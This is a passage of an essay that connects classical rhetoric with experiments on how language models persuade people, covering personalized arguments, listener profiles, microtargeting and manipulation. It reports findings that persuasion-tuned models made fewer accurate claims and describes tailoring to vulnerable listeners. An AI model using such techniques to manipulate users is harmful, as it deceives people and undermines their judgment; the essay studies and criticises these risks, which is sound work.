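Garsten also makes Kant too much of an enemy. At one point he calls Kant authoritarian, which is odd because Kant wrote an essay urging people to have the courage to use their own understanding. David Marshall observes that Garsten, almost despite himself, shows Hobbes, Rousseau and Kant reworking rhetoric as well as attacking it. Kant and Garsten both want the listener to judge for himself, but they disagree about whether his feelings help him do it.

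### A doctor's advice, with and without fear

Suppose a man of sixty has high blood pressure, and his doctor thinks he should take tablets for it. Of a hundred men like him, ten will have a stroke in the next ten years without the tablets and seven with them. (These figures are invented.) The man's father lost his speech after a stroke and lived four more years, and the man has dreaded the same thing ever since. The doctor knows this because he told her.

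She could give him the figures, describe the side effects and ask what he wants to do. Or she could say all this and add, "You remember how it was for your father. That is what we are trying to prevent."

Locke would approve of the plain advice. The added words are literally true and contain no figure of speech, so he could object to them only for moving the man's passions. They might count as clearness for a patient who had no idea what a stroke was. But this man watched his father for four years and knows what the word means. The reminder is there to frighten him, so Locke would probably cut it.

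For Kant, it would matter when she said it. If the man has heard the figures and has time to consider them, the reminder can vividly illustrate what is at stake. If she begins with his father, sees him turn pale and gets his consent before she mentions that the tablets help three men in a hundred, she has won him over before he has weighed anything. The fact that the tablets are good for him does not excuse her. On Leeten's reading, she is also at fault if she learned to use the reminder on a course about getting patients to agree, even if she saves it until last.

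Garsten would probably prefer the advice that mentions the father. The man's fear is a large part of why the figures matter to him, and if he hears only numbers, he may do whatever the doctor thinks best instead of judging for himself. He can also argue about his father more easily than about statistics. He might reply that his father smoked forty cigarettes a day and never saw a doctor, and that neither is true of him.

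Garsten's answer is the most persuasive as long as the fear bears on the decision. It would not cover a doctor who told the man that only cowards refuse tablets. All three would reject that, and Aristotle would have called it speaking outside the subject. Even a relevant fear can be out of proportion. Because the man remembers those four silent years, three men in a hundred may feel to him like nearly all of them. The doctor can check for this by asking him to explain in his own words what the tablets would change. If he says they will stop him ending up like his father, she should go back to the figures.

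## Experiments on fitting machine-written arguments to the listener

The doctor's reminder would have meant little to a man whose father was in good health. Plato thought that such knowledge of the listener decides whether a speech persuades. For most of history nobody could measure how much it contributes, because a speaker can't forget what he knows about his listener for the sake of a comparison. Researchers can now come close with large language models. They can give a model a profile of the listener in a randomly chosen half of the conversations and withhold it in the rest. If people change their minds more when the model has the profile, the profile made the difference.

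Experimenters usually call this kind of tailoring personalization. Measuring its effect requires comparing tailored machine arguments with untailored ones, but some experimenters compare the tailored ones only with human arguments or with no argument at all.

### GPT-4 in debate

The best-known evidence for tailoring has this weakness. For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 900 people in the United States for ten-minute written debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against either another participant or OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Half of the opponents of each type received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition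 from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

The researchers compared the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an 81% rise in the odds is a smaller rise in the chance. The last column of the table converts the odds into chances for a hypothetical case in which 30 people in 100 reach a given level of agreement after debating a person who has no information about them.

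| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval | People in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person without the facts | baseline | | 30 |
| Person with the facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 27 |
| GPT-4 without the facts | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 34 |
| GPT-4 with the facts | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | 44 |

Only GPT-4 with the facts reliably beat the baseline. Some later papers give its advantage as 81.7%, a figure from the preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), which appeared a month before the team stopped recruiting. The two figures barely differ, but both compare GPT-4, given the six facts, with a person who didn't have them, so neither separates the effect of the facts from the effect of debating GPT-4.

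Comparing the two GPT-4 rows isolates the effect of tailoring. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, or 49% higher odds with the facts than without them. The researchers originally called this difference statistically significant, but they had made a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) puts the gain at 48.7%, with a 95% interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The researchers now say this comparison alone can't establish that personal data gave GPT-4 an extra advantage. The facts may well have helped, but 150 debates of each type were too few to tell.

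If the six facts about the listener did help GPT-4 persuade, the style of its arguments doesn't explain it, because it wrote in much the same way without them. Salvi and colleagues suspect that it raised different issues. That would be close to Aristotle's way of adapting a speech through its premises, and the six facts are about as coarse as his classes of listeners.

### A test with 76,977 people

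*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had enough participants to detect a much smaller effect. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the gap between the participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

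They tried three ways of tailoring:

1. They added the participant's initial rating, and his or her written explanation of it, to the model's instructions.
2. They gave models further training on earlier conversations together with this information and nine demographic and political facts about each participant.
3. They trained a second model on the same data to predict which replies would persuade a given person, and used it to choose among the replies that the first model proposed.

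The third method is a full listener model, since it predicts how a particular person will respond to a particular message. Yet tailoring added only 0.43 points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any experiment. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so tailoring accounted for less than a twentieth of that.

Instructions about strategy mattered more. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.34 points, while models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.60. Moral reframing, which presents a proposal in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences, did worse than the simple instruction. These two strategies resemble the classical advice to start from what the listener already thinks. The factual strategy also made some models less accurate.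 For one version of GPT-4o, fact-checking rated 62% of claims accurate under the factual strategy and 78% under the others.

The figure of 0.43 measures what a profile adds to a conversation that already reveals a good deal about the listener. The untailored models could read everything the participants typed, and someone who opposes a new tax will usually say why. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Part of that gain may come from answering the listener's actual objections, as Socrates does, although a conversation also leaves room for more arguments. If answering objections does account for part of the gain, most of the benefit of knowing the listener comes from what he says in the conversation.

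### Personalities, opinions and adverts

Smaller studies have fitted messages to psychological traits instead of politics. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, asked 400 people to judge adverts written for readers high in openness or in neuroticism. Participants chose the language model's advert 51.1% of the time and the human expert's 48.9%, which is no real difference. In a second experiment, 800 people compared adverts that used general principles of persuasion, such as appeals to authority or scarcity, and chose the model's 59.1% of the time. The first result suggests that a machine can tailor adverts as well as a professional, but the experiment didn't test whether tailoring helps to sell anything, because both adverts were tailored.

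Aristotle said that people think well of speeches that reflect their own character. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) tested a similar idea in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, in which 1,000 people discussed a controversial topic with a model for three to five minutes. The researchers told the model to behave like an extrovert or an introvert, and to argue for or against the proposition. Participants found a model that shared their opinion more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive, which fits Aristotle's claim. Matching their personality had little or no effect, and introverts rated the introverted model as less trustworthy and less competent, which apparently contradicts it. Participants who found a model that shared their opinion persuasive had not necessarily changed their minds, since it was arguing for what they already believed.

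*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) directly measured changes of opinion in 835 people who read texts on ten political issues. Four of the five groups read texts that a model had fitted to each reader's profile. GPT-4's fitted texts moved readers no more than neutral texts did. A small model's texts moved readers 0.30 standard deviations more after the researchers trained it on persuasive arguments than before. No group read an untailored persuasive text, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of tailoring.

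Dalmiere and colleagues mistakenly treated the 81.2% figure as the effect of personalization when they decided how many participants to recruit. They multiplied the natural logarithm of 1.812 by √3/π, a standard conversion, and got an expected effect of 0.33 standard deviations. The same formula gives 0.22 for the corrected comparison between GPT-4 with and without the facts, and that estimate is itself very uncertain.

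### Experts against a model without a profile

Language models can also outdo skilled human persuaders without a profile of the listener. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first posted June 2026) reported four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 written conversations. In the first three, listeners discussed one of ten British policy proposals. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for cash prizes.

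The debaters moved their listeners by 8.3 points on the 100-point scale, and the models moved theirs 4.6 points more. The models also beat 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points. The researchers gave all the models the same strategy of providing information, and the main text describes no tailoring to personal data.

The models' advantage came mostly from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a group of models to roughly the debaters' length and pace, these models did only as well as debaters who had spent eight hours studying the AI that beat them. Models made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. The number of claims closely predicted persuasion, whether or not the claims were true.

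Hackenburg and colleagues offer several possible reasons why the number of claims matters. One is that a persuader who makes more claims is more likely to find an argument that appeals to the listener. If that is right, making many claims can substitute for knowing the listener's soul. Socrates' speaker has to work out which speech will suit Phaedrus, whereas a program that makes 37 claims in a quarter of an hour can succeed even if most of them fail. A profile might then help more when space is short, as in a text message. Giving the profile to the slowed models could test this, but the experimenters did not do so.

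The human persuaders did not gain much from attending to the listener either. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the listener's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the others. But the persuaders chose their own strategies, so they may have turned to personal appeals with listeners who were harder to convince.

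In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, they increased giving by about 7 pence per person, while Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, increased it by about 21 pence. Claude's instructions were to explain what a donation achieves, and it again used the same strategy with every listener.

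### ARGUS and its imagined audience

A program called ARGUS comes closer to Plato's procedure for matching speeches to souls. Hu (2026), in *ARGUS*, describes a system that writes a profile of its audience before it plans an argument. It works in five stages:

1. It analyses the proposition and searches the web for background if necessary.
2. It writes a profile of the audience, listing the positions they probably hold, the motive behind each, the emotional themes that affect them and the values they care about, such as a "desire for personal safety". It also suggests how to reconcile its own case with those values.
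3. It plans the argument as a series of subtopics, labels each as logos, pathos, ethos or evidence, looks up supporting facts and notes the objection it expects.
4. It writes the argument.
5. It scores the draft and revises the weakest parts.

ARGUS bases its plan on the audience profile, using more emotion and more appeals to credibility for an audience likely to resist, and more logic and evidence for an analytical one. Hu therefore supplies a rule pairing kinds of listener with kinds of speech, which Plato left out. But ARGUS infers its audience from the proposition and the side it has to argue, rather than from an actual listener, so it usually addresses a class of people, those who hold the opposite view, as Aristotle's speaker does. It also delivers the whole argument at once, so it can't choose when to speak or stop.

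Hu compared ARGUS with four simpler methods on three collections of debate topics, using three underlying language models. ARGUS won 58% to 89% of head-to-head comparisons judged by a separate model, GPT-5.4. Its advantage was less consistent when the judge scored each argument separately for persuasiveness on a five-point scale. With GPT-5-mini as the underlying model, a method that drafts a plan and follows it scored slightly higher than ARGUS on two of the three collections.

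Hu then had language models play resistant readers and reports that ARGUS was good at changing their positions. This test has the same weakness as Plato's demonstration with Phaedrus, because the listener is invented. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Jared Moore (not the Plato scholar), Goodman and colleagues (2026) compared simulated listeners with real ones and found that language models told to play a listener do not change their minds as people do. One simulated listener responded far too readily to a naive persuader. Success with simulated readers is therefore weak evidence that the audience profile would help to persuade a person.

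The same researchers also recorded how persuasive messages used logos, pathos and ethos. More ethos went with less persuasion, both in a small sample of 32 conversations and in the 750 observations from Salvi's debates. This counts somewhat against ARGUS's rule of using more ethos on resistant audiences. It counts less against Aristotle, because he meant the character that a speaker shows in his speech, while the researchers' examples of ethos are mentions of authorities, such as an emergency-room doctor.

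### Why the results differ

Experiments have reached different answers partly because they gave the persuader different information. A persuader learns little about a person from six demographic facts. For example, a college-educated woman of forty who votes Democrat may hold almost any view about school uniforms. Salvi and colleagues expect stronger effects from personality traits and moral values. Work by Matz and colleagues in 2024, summarised by Dalmiere and colleagues, gives this some support. In four studies with 1,788 participants, messages that ChatGPT had fitted to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than generic messages did.

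But thin data can't be the whole explanation. The 76,977 British participants had told the models what they thought about the issue and why, which is more useful than knowing their age, and the gain was still tiny. The gain probably depends as much on what the tailored message is compared with as on the profile. In the British experiments, the untailored persuader was often a capable model in conversation with the participant. A profile adds less to that than to a short generic advert that can't respond to its reader.

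Results also depend on what researchers measure. Changing a survey answer takes little effort, and people's conduct does not always change with their attitudes. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a paper on persuaders that adapt to bodily signals, describes experiments on conversations about charity in which researchers varied the AI's emotional language and personality. These changes affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect donations. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which information-dense conversations, though very good at changing attitudes, were less effective at getting people to act politically. Tailoring might help more with action than with opinion, for instance by finding the practical obstacle that keeps a particular person from voting, but none of the large experiments that isolate the effect of tailoring has tested this.

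### Longer acquaintance

Most of these persuaders addressed their listener only once, whereas Socrates had known Phaedrus for years. *Talk2AI* (2026), a collection of conversations between people and language models, follows the same participants for four weeks on a single topic, such as climate change. Its introduction notes that existing studies usually measure opinion immediately after one exposure. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four models, so the data are better suited to comparing models than to testing tailoring.

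The closest test of accumulated knowledge about the listener is Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), in which 992 people talked to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. For one group, the model received summaries of the earlier conversations. For another, it received a profile based on a long survey of the participant's life, habits and personality. For a third, it started afresh every day.

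Participants rated the first two models as much more personalised than the third. Yet the people who used those two felt no closer to their model than the third group did to theirs, and were no more willing to accept impossible suggestions. After the first session, they were less inclined to take the model's advice, though the gap narrowed over the week. The researchers suggest that people may find it presumptuous when a program seems to know them too soon. That can't explain the result for the group whose model used summaries, because on the first day there was nothing to summarise. But that model already had its instructions on how to personalise, and these may have put people off.

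Two exploratory results, both with small effects, point the other way. People whose model remembered earlier conversations accepted more of its plausible suggestions in a final task, and their disclosures about themselves increased faster from day to day. The second result is worth following up, because a program that remembers what people say may lead them to say more, and so build a better profile of them without asking. But the models in this study gave advice and had no position to argue for, so it can't show how well a persuader would use the same history.

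### What a small average effect can hide

Models that had only the conversation to go on persuaded people almost as well as models that also had a profile of the listener, which added 0.43 points. This is strong evidence against Socrates' suggestion in the *Phaedrus* that a speaker who does not know the listener's soul will often fail. For political opinions and conversations of about ten minutes, matching speech to soul adds much less than Plato supposed.

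Tailoring could have a small average effect because it changes a few people's opinions a lot. If it moved one person in ten by 4.3 points and had no effect on the rest, the average would be the same 0.43 points. Moore and colleagues asked people for their opinion after each message in a conversation and sorted them into two groups by how their answers changed. One group of 44 hardly moved, while the other group of 40 moved a lot at first and then drifted part of the way back. The sorting method produces however many groups the researchers specify, so these may not be natural kinds of listener. The results do suggest that most people can respond very differently from the average, but nobody has shown that a profile would identify the persuadable ones in advance or suggest what to tell them.

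The average measures what three methods extracted from one set of data, and a better model of the listener might extract more from the same data. A statement of someone's opinion and the reasons for it also leaves out what has changed that person's mind before, which a persuader would most like to know. But if the same good argument works on nearly everyone, even perfect knowledge of the listener would add little. Salvi and colleagues note that researchers dispute how much people differ in what persuades them.

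To settle the question, someone would have to try many arguments on the same people, record which ones changed their minds, and test whether a model trained on those records could persuade them better than an equally capable model that wasn't. This would be closer than any questionnaire to how Socrates learned to handle Phaedrus. The data would also be dangerous. Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example transcripts from their 2026 experiments, following a policy of the UK AI Security Institute, which supported the work. They explain that the transcripts often contain personal data, and that anyone who also had a record of who changed their mind could use them to train a more persuasive model.

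## Whether the classical view permits far better models of the listener

Suppose someone trained a program on records of which arguments had changed which people's minds. If it worked, its owner could predict how each of several million people would respond to a given message, perhaps better than their friends could. Neither Plato nor Aristotle says whether a persuader may use such a listener model, since Plato never imagined one and Aristotle thought no theory could cover individuals. But their advice to speakers seems to imply that he may.

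### The argument for permission

The argument has four steps:

1. A good speech fits its listener.
2. The better a speaker knows the listener, the better he can make the speech fit.
3. Neither Plato nor Aristotle says that there is anything about a listener that a speaker should not know.
4. So a persuader who knows his listeners far better than any orator could does nothing wrong by classical standards, and we should prefer him to one who guesses.

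No ancient author argues this, but some people who study persuasive programs make partly similar arguments. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI mastering the art of persuasion*, the marketing scholar Jake Teeny traces personalized persuasion back to Aristotle but says the hyper-personalized future has not arrived. *What Makes a Message Persuasive* (2021) uses Aristotle's categories to guide the design of programs that write persuasive text, and predicts that such programs will persuade by fitting the message to its recipient.

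Other modern writers use the *Rhetoric* to describe persuasion they fear. Nelson's *From the Agora to the Algorithm* (2025) uses it as a framework for analysing social media. The MIT Press Reader's *How Data-Fueled Neurotargeting Could Kill Democracy* argues that pathos has become "datafied" and leaves little room for logos. Nagy's *Anytime, anything, anyone* (2026) compares deepfakes, fabricated recordings of real people, with the bad arguments that Aristotle catalogues. One such argument is that Paris must be high-minded because he lives alone on a mountain, as high-minded men do. Nagy thinks people trust deepfakes by similar reasoning, assuming that a fake wouldn't look like this. Nagy's comparison identifies a mistake, but calling an appeal pathos does not, since Aristotle counts pathos among the proper means of persuasion.

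The best support for the argument is that we already let doctors and teachers understand us better than we understand ourselves. A doctor usually knows more about the patient's body than the patient does. A good teacher can see, when the pupil can't, that he keeps getting fractions wrong because he has misunderstood the bottom number. Plato models the speaker on a doctor, and his man with the drugs is dangerous because he knows too little about his patients.

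This seems to apply to persuasion too. A health service trying to reassure parents about a vaccine might publish a leaflet that answers the ten most common worries. A program with the information that one mother's nephew had a seizure after an injection could give her the evidence about seizures and leave out the other nine worries, which seems to wrong no one.

But a doctor's file could also record that a patient agrees to anything after five in the afternoon, because she is tired and wants to go home. Most patients would be alarmed to find such a note, even if everything they had agreed to was good for them. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging, and explains why information technology is suited to manipulation. The separate term is useful for describing a doctor who saves his difficult requests for five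 o'clock, since he neither lies nor forces anyone.

A defender of the argument can reply that a considerate doctor would use the same note to avoid raising anything important after five. This is a good reply, and it suggests that Plato and Aristotle may have been right not to limit what a speaker can know. Any limits would have to be on how he uses that knowledge, and listeners would need some protection if he ignored those limits.

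### What the texts require and what they assume

The third step is true, but Plato and Aristotle wrote for men who spoke aloud to people they could see. Eight features of that setting gave listeners some protection, and Plato and Aristotle state only some of them as duties.

| Protection | How the texts treat it | When a program addresses millions privately |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker knows the truth. | Plato demands it, partly as an aid to persuasion. Aristotle says we must not persuade people of what is wrong. | Still possible, but not necessary for success |
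| He cares for the listener's good. | Plato's comparison with medicine asks for it. Aristotle's definition of rhetoric does not. | Depends on who runs the program |
| His speech can answer questions. | Plato ranks such speech above writing and recitation. | Survives, and often improves |
| Everyone hears the same speech. | Both take it for granted in courts and assemblies. | Disappears |
| An opponent replies. | Aristotle takes it for granted and relies on it. | Disappears unless someone restores it |
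| The art covers only classes of people. | Aristotle states it as a limit on theory, not as a duty. | Disappears as far as the program can predict individuals |
| Speaker and listener are roughly equal. | Both mostly take it for granted. | Disappears |
| Learning about souls takes long labour. | Plato states it as a fact and praises the effort. | Mostly disappears |

### Truth, care and answers

We have to decide who the persuader is before we can ask whether he knows the truth or cares about his listeners. In *Sophistry on steroids*, McKenna (2025) notes that persuasion is by definition intentional, and that many people doubt whether programs have intentions. He therefore treats the program as a technology of persuasion and the people who run it as the persuaders. On this view, the classical duties fall on the company or campaign that runs the program.

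A campaign could check every claim before sending it, but it may not want to, since the instructions that made some models more persuasive in the British experiments also made them less accurate. Plato's speaker faced the same temptation, so machines did not create this problem. McKenna doubts that listeners are irrational to be persuaded by machines. He imagines a chatbot that gives someone many good arguments against raising taxes on the rich, and the person thinks them over and becomes less confident that taxes should rise. McKenna sees this as an ordinary case of changing one's mind in response to reasons. He says a well-informed friend might be a better guide than the chatbot, but an ill-informed friend would be a worse one, and few people have friends who are well informed about everything.

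Care for the listener is less secure. Antonius studied his judges for the benefit of his client, and a campaign studies voters for the benefit of its candidate. Better engineering doesn't change who benefits. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay on an online forum, suggests that the bigger dangers may come after engineers have solved, in some narrow sense, "alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. A program that did what its owner wanted would do so whether the owner was a doctor or a swindler.

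Irani reads Plato as saying that how we approach argument reveals what we want from other people. If so, a campaign that pays to find out which voters are lonely has shown what it wants from them before it sends a message. Irani does not apply this reading to campaigns, however, and a charity might want the same list to visit the people on it.

Programs do best at answering questions. Socrates objected that a written text always gives the same answer, but a chatbot does not. Athenian jurors could shout at a speaker but had no turn to question him, while anyone can ask a chatbot to explain its answers for as long as they like. If Plato's only complaint against books and orators was that they could not reply, he would have no reason to object to chatbots.

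Socrates also complains in the Phaedrus that a written text needs its author to defend it. McKenna compares persuasive programs to the popular image of the sophists, "arguers for hire" who will make a case for any conclusion, though he allows that this may be unfair to the real sophists. A human persuader either believes what he says or has to appear to believe it, so he loses something if his argument collapses. A chatbot will argue to one person that eating meat is wrong and to the next, if asked, that it is fine, so however long a listener questions it, no one stands by the answers.

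Sarra (2026), in *Legal Persuasion in the Age of AI*, draws a distinction that helps specify what good answers would have to achieve. Persuasion is a psychological effect, while persuasiveness is a speech's ability to withstand rational objections in a particular dispute. A speech that withstands such objections may still fail to persuade a prejudiced judge, and an advert may persuade millions without ever facing an objection. Sarra thinks advanced programs could achieve both persuasion and persuasiveness.

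However, a speech has to withstand only the objections that somebody raises. In a private conversation only the listener can raise them, and a persuader with a good enough model of the listener could predict which ones the listener will think of. He could prepare for those and use weak arguments where he expects no challenge. Sarra does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from his distinction. Phaedrus, who could have asked Socrates what "the things that are" meant but did not, was easy to predict in this way.

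### An honest campaign with many versions

A persuader can mislead people by choosing what each of them hears, even if everything he says is true and well argued. Mitchell (2024) argues this in *A Too Intimate Internet*, without drawing on Plato or Aristotle. He imagines a politician, Peter, who resolves to win an election by rational argument alone. Peter has several good arguments for his policies, but people have short attention spans, and each argument persuades some voters more than others. So he gathers data on the electorate and shows each voter only the arguments most likely to convince that person. He sends nothing to people he can't win over, because they might start preparing objections.

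Mitchell's criticism relies on the philosopher Paul Grice's view that people in a conversation normally expect one another to follow certain maxims, one of which is to be as informative as the purpose of the exchange requires. If a driver asks me the way to the station and I direct him down a road that I know is one-way against him, I have told him the truth about where the station is but still misled him. Peter's voters assume that he would have mentioned any other issue he cared about, so they believe they have seen the whole candidate when they have seen only a part chosen for them.

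Peter could say that he left things out to be brief, which is another of Grice's maxims. Mitchell answers that online campaigns repeat themselves. A voter who sees the same argument twenty times could have seen several arguments in the same space.

Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, define rational persuasion in a way that Peter fully satisfies. He gives voters only reasons, and they change their minds because they recognise those reasons, as he intends. Mitchell and Douglas argue that such persuasion can still be wrong, and that online settings make this more likely. Marin (2024), in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, attributes the wrong to the environment. If Marin is right, the remedy would be to repair the setting, and a persuader might then use a detailed listener model innocently. But on Mitchell and Douglas's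 view, he might sometimes have to refrain from using one even in a better setting.

Mitchell's argument depends on what voters expect. Grice distinguished secretly violating a maxim from openly opting out of it, and Peter could opt out by printing "We chose this message for you" at the top. Many people already assume that online adverts are chosen for them. But Mitchell also thinks that in a democracy voters should judge candidates on all their merits and flaws, and the label wouldn't tell them what Peter had left out. He could meet that demand only by making his other messages easy to find.

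His omissions would have mattered less in Athens, where nobody expected a litigant to give the whole case, since his opponent was about to speak. In the debate about the alliance, a speaker also could not tell the young men about the king's unbeaten record without the old men hearing it, whereas private messages would let him do so.

A defender of private tailoring can point to the *Phaedrus* itself, where Plato's best example of persuasion is a conversation between two men alone. Socrates says that his art works in private as well as in public, so good persuasion doesn't always require a shared audience. This is true, and it would be absurd to forbid a doctor to speak to one patient at a time. But the conversation was not secret. At the end, Socrates tells Phaedrus to report their conclusions to Lysias, whose speech they have been criticising, so that he can take them into account. Phaedrus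 can do this because Socrates has told him everything in person, whereas a voter who forwards Peter's message passes on one version without knowing what the others contain.

### An illustration with 501 jurors

In a hypothetical Athenian trial before 501 jurors, the prosecutor makes a false claim. The defendant hears the whole speech, so he knows of the claim and answers it in front of the same jurors.

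Now suppose the prosecutor sends each juror a private speech instead. Of the 501 versions, 496 are accurate and 5 contain the false claim. The defendant, or an official checking on his behalf, has time to read 50 versions chosen at random. To miss the false claim, he must leave all 5 of those versions among the 451 that he doesn't read. The chance that the first of them is unread is 451 in 501. If it is, 450 unread versions remain among the other 500, so the chance for the second is 450 in 500, and so on:

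(451 ÷ 501) × (450 ÷ 500) × (449 ÷ 499) × (448 ÷ 498) × (447 ÷ 497) ≈ 0.59

He therefore has about a 41% chance of finding at least one false version. Reading 100 versions would raise his chance to 67%, and he would have to read 225 to reach 95%. Five votes could turn a defeat by 246 to 255 into a victory by 251 to 250.

Larger audiences make checking much harder. If 5 messages in a million contain the claim, a checker who reads 50 has about one chance in 4,000 of finding any. If the proportion stayed at 1%, his chance would stay near 40%. A persuader with a good listener model would also send the five messages to the people least likely to doubt the claim or repeat it to anyone.

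Computers can also help the checker. A law could require campaigns to put every message in a public archive, and a program could read all 501 versions in seconds. *Persuasion Index* (2026) describes a tool that might help and proposes using it in safety audits of persuasive AI. The tool scores a text on 15 dimensions, grouped under logos, ethos and pathos. These scores describe rhetorical strategies visible in the wording. An auditor might learn from them that five jurors received an unusually frightening speech, but would need other evidence to decide whether the fear was justified.

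An archive would solve the problem of finding the claim, but the defendant would still have to reach the same five people before they voted, with a reply they were willing to read. In court he did this just by speaking next. Aristotle's confidence that truth is easier to argue for depends on something like that arrangement, because truth has no advantage if the jurors never compare the two sides.

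### Knowing people who do not know you

Aristotle confined his theory to classes of listener because he thought individuals too varied for systematic study. If a program can study individuals systematically, his reason no longer applies, and nothing else in the *Rhetoric* rules out modelling them. Advertisers similarly distinguish audience segmentation from microtargeting, as Lewandowsky, Carrella and colleagues explain in a 2025 presentation. A company that keeps cosmetics adverts out of motorcycle magazines is segmenting its audience, much as Aristotle's speaker separates young men from old.

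Going back to addressing listeners by class would not be enough to protect people. Lewandowsky and colleagues describe clinics in Mexico and Arizona that sold "alternative" cancer treatments and used Google search keywords to reach cancer patients. Cancer patients are a class, and the clinics needed to know only that each person had cancer. How finely a persuader divides his audience matters less here than whether he reaches people when they are most desperate.

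Sarra objects to knowledge of the individual listener in itself. He says that a system must process enough data about the recipient's person and circumstances to personalise a message, which makes the practice invasive. Limiting the data makes the system less effective. He also notes that an electoral study found no such benefit from personalisation, and the large British experiments found only a small one. In such cases, the listener still loses some privacy even though the persuader gains little.

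Sarra also doubts that legal or ethical limits can last, because people who equate progress with technical power will see any deliberate inefficiency as something to overcome. He is too pessimistic. The Athenians timed speeches with water clocks, and the Areopagus forbade litigants to speak off the subject. Both rules deliberately made speakers less effective, and the Athenians kept them because they valued a good verdict more than effective speaking.

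The texts offer less evidence of rough equality between speaker and listener. Aristotle expects an audience that can't follow long arguments, and Gorgias boasted of handling crowds who knew less about speaking than he did. But speakers and listeners had similar opportunities to study each other. A citizen who sat on a jury one month might argue a case the next, and jurors and speakers could watch each other's faces. Socrates and Phaedrus also know each other's weakness.

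Stuff's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you* (2026) contrasts chatbots with a used-car salesman, whose motive is obvious and whom the customer can walk away from. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) expected increasingly humanlike systems to form ongoing relationships with their users and become more persuasive as a result. A language model can draw on hundreds of earlier conversations in which the user asked about a relationship, a health scare or a debt. Friends also learn such things about each other, but the user learns almost nothing about the company that keeps the conversations or how it predicts what will persuade him.

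In the Perseids translation of the Phaedrus, Socrates calls the handbook writers deceivers who conceal the nature of the soul "though they know it very well". He is probably being sarcastic, since he goes on to explain what they would have to learn. But he does want the handbooks to include an account of souls, which a listener could read too. Aristotle likewise wants a speaker to study unfair arguments so that he can refute them. Neither of them says so, but their views suggest that a persuader who keeps his listener model secret denies listeners the defence that teaching rhetoric was supposed to give them.

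McKenna has the best answer to these worries. Drawing on work by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, he argues that evolution has made people look out for signs that someone is untrustworthy or doesn't have their interests at heart. This is why adverts and propaganda usually have small effects, and he thinks there may be limits on how persuadable people are, whatever the technology. The small gains from profiles in the experiments support him but don't settle the matter, because a persuader who knew which signs a particular person looks for could remove them, and none of those experiments gave the persuader a record of what had previously won that person's trust.

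### When learning about souls is cheap

Socrates warns that learning the kinds of soul takes a lot of work. That work limited the harm a speaker could do, though Socrates never gives this as a reason for it. Someone who spent ten years learning to read people could use his skill on only a few of them at a time. The makers of a program do the work once and can then apply the result to each further listener with little extra effort.

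McKenna thinks this is the main reason to worry about persuasive AI. People rely on one another for arguments, since nobody can think of them all, and they think better when good arguments on every side are in circulation. He calls this supply the "marketplace of arguments". Writing and publishing an argument used to take time, but the owners of a language model can produce huge numbers of them in minutes. Only a handful of companies have the money and skill to build the leading models, and even if they meant well, they could determine which arguments most people see. When McKenna wrote, the evidence suggested that AI was about as persuasive as people. In the more recent experiments, AI beat champion debaters, which weakens his doubts about its power but doesn't affect his argument about scale.

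Sarra sees a related danger in Aristotle's accepted opinions. Language models are good at finding the commonplaces that recur most often in large collections of text. If people use these models to write speeches, the models will in effect determine which opinions count as accepted, and Sarra expects this to increase conformity. Aristotle also included the opinions of the wise, who may be few, so counting how often a view appears would miss part of what he meant.

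A defender might answer that Plato did not object to large-scale persuasion. Arcand (2024) argues that Plato applies the artful rhetoric of the *Phaedrus* to whole cities, the imagined societies of the *Republic* and the *Laws*. But the lawgiver in the *Laws* addresses his persuasive introductions to all the citizens, who can compare what they have read. The *Republic* is a less comfortable precedent because its rulers tell the citizens a noble lie about their origins. If Plato permits persuasion on this scale, he permits it only for rulers he has stipulated to be wise.

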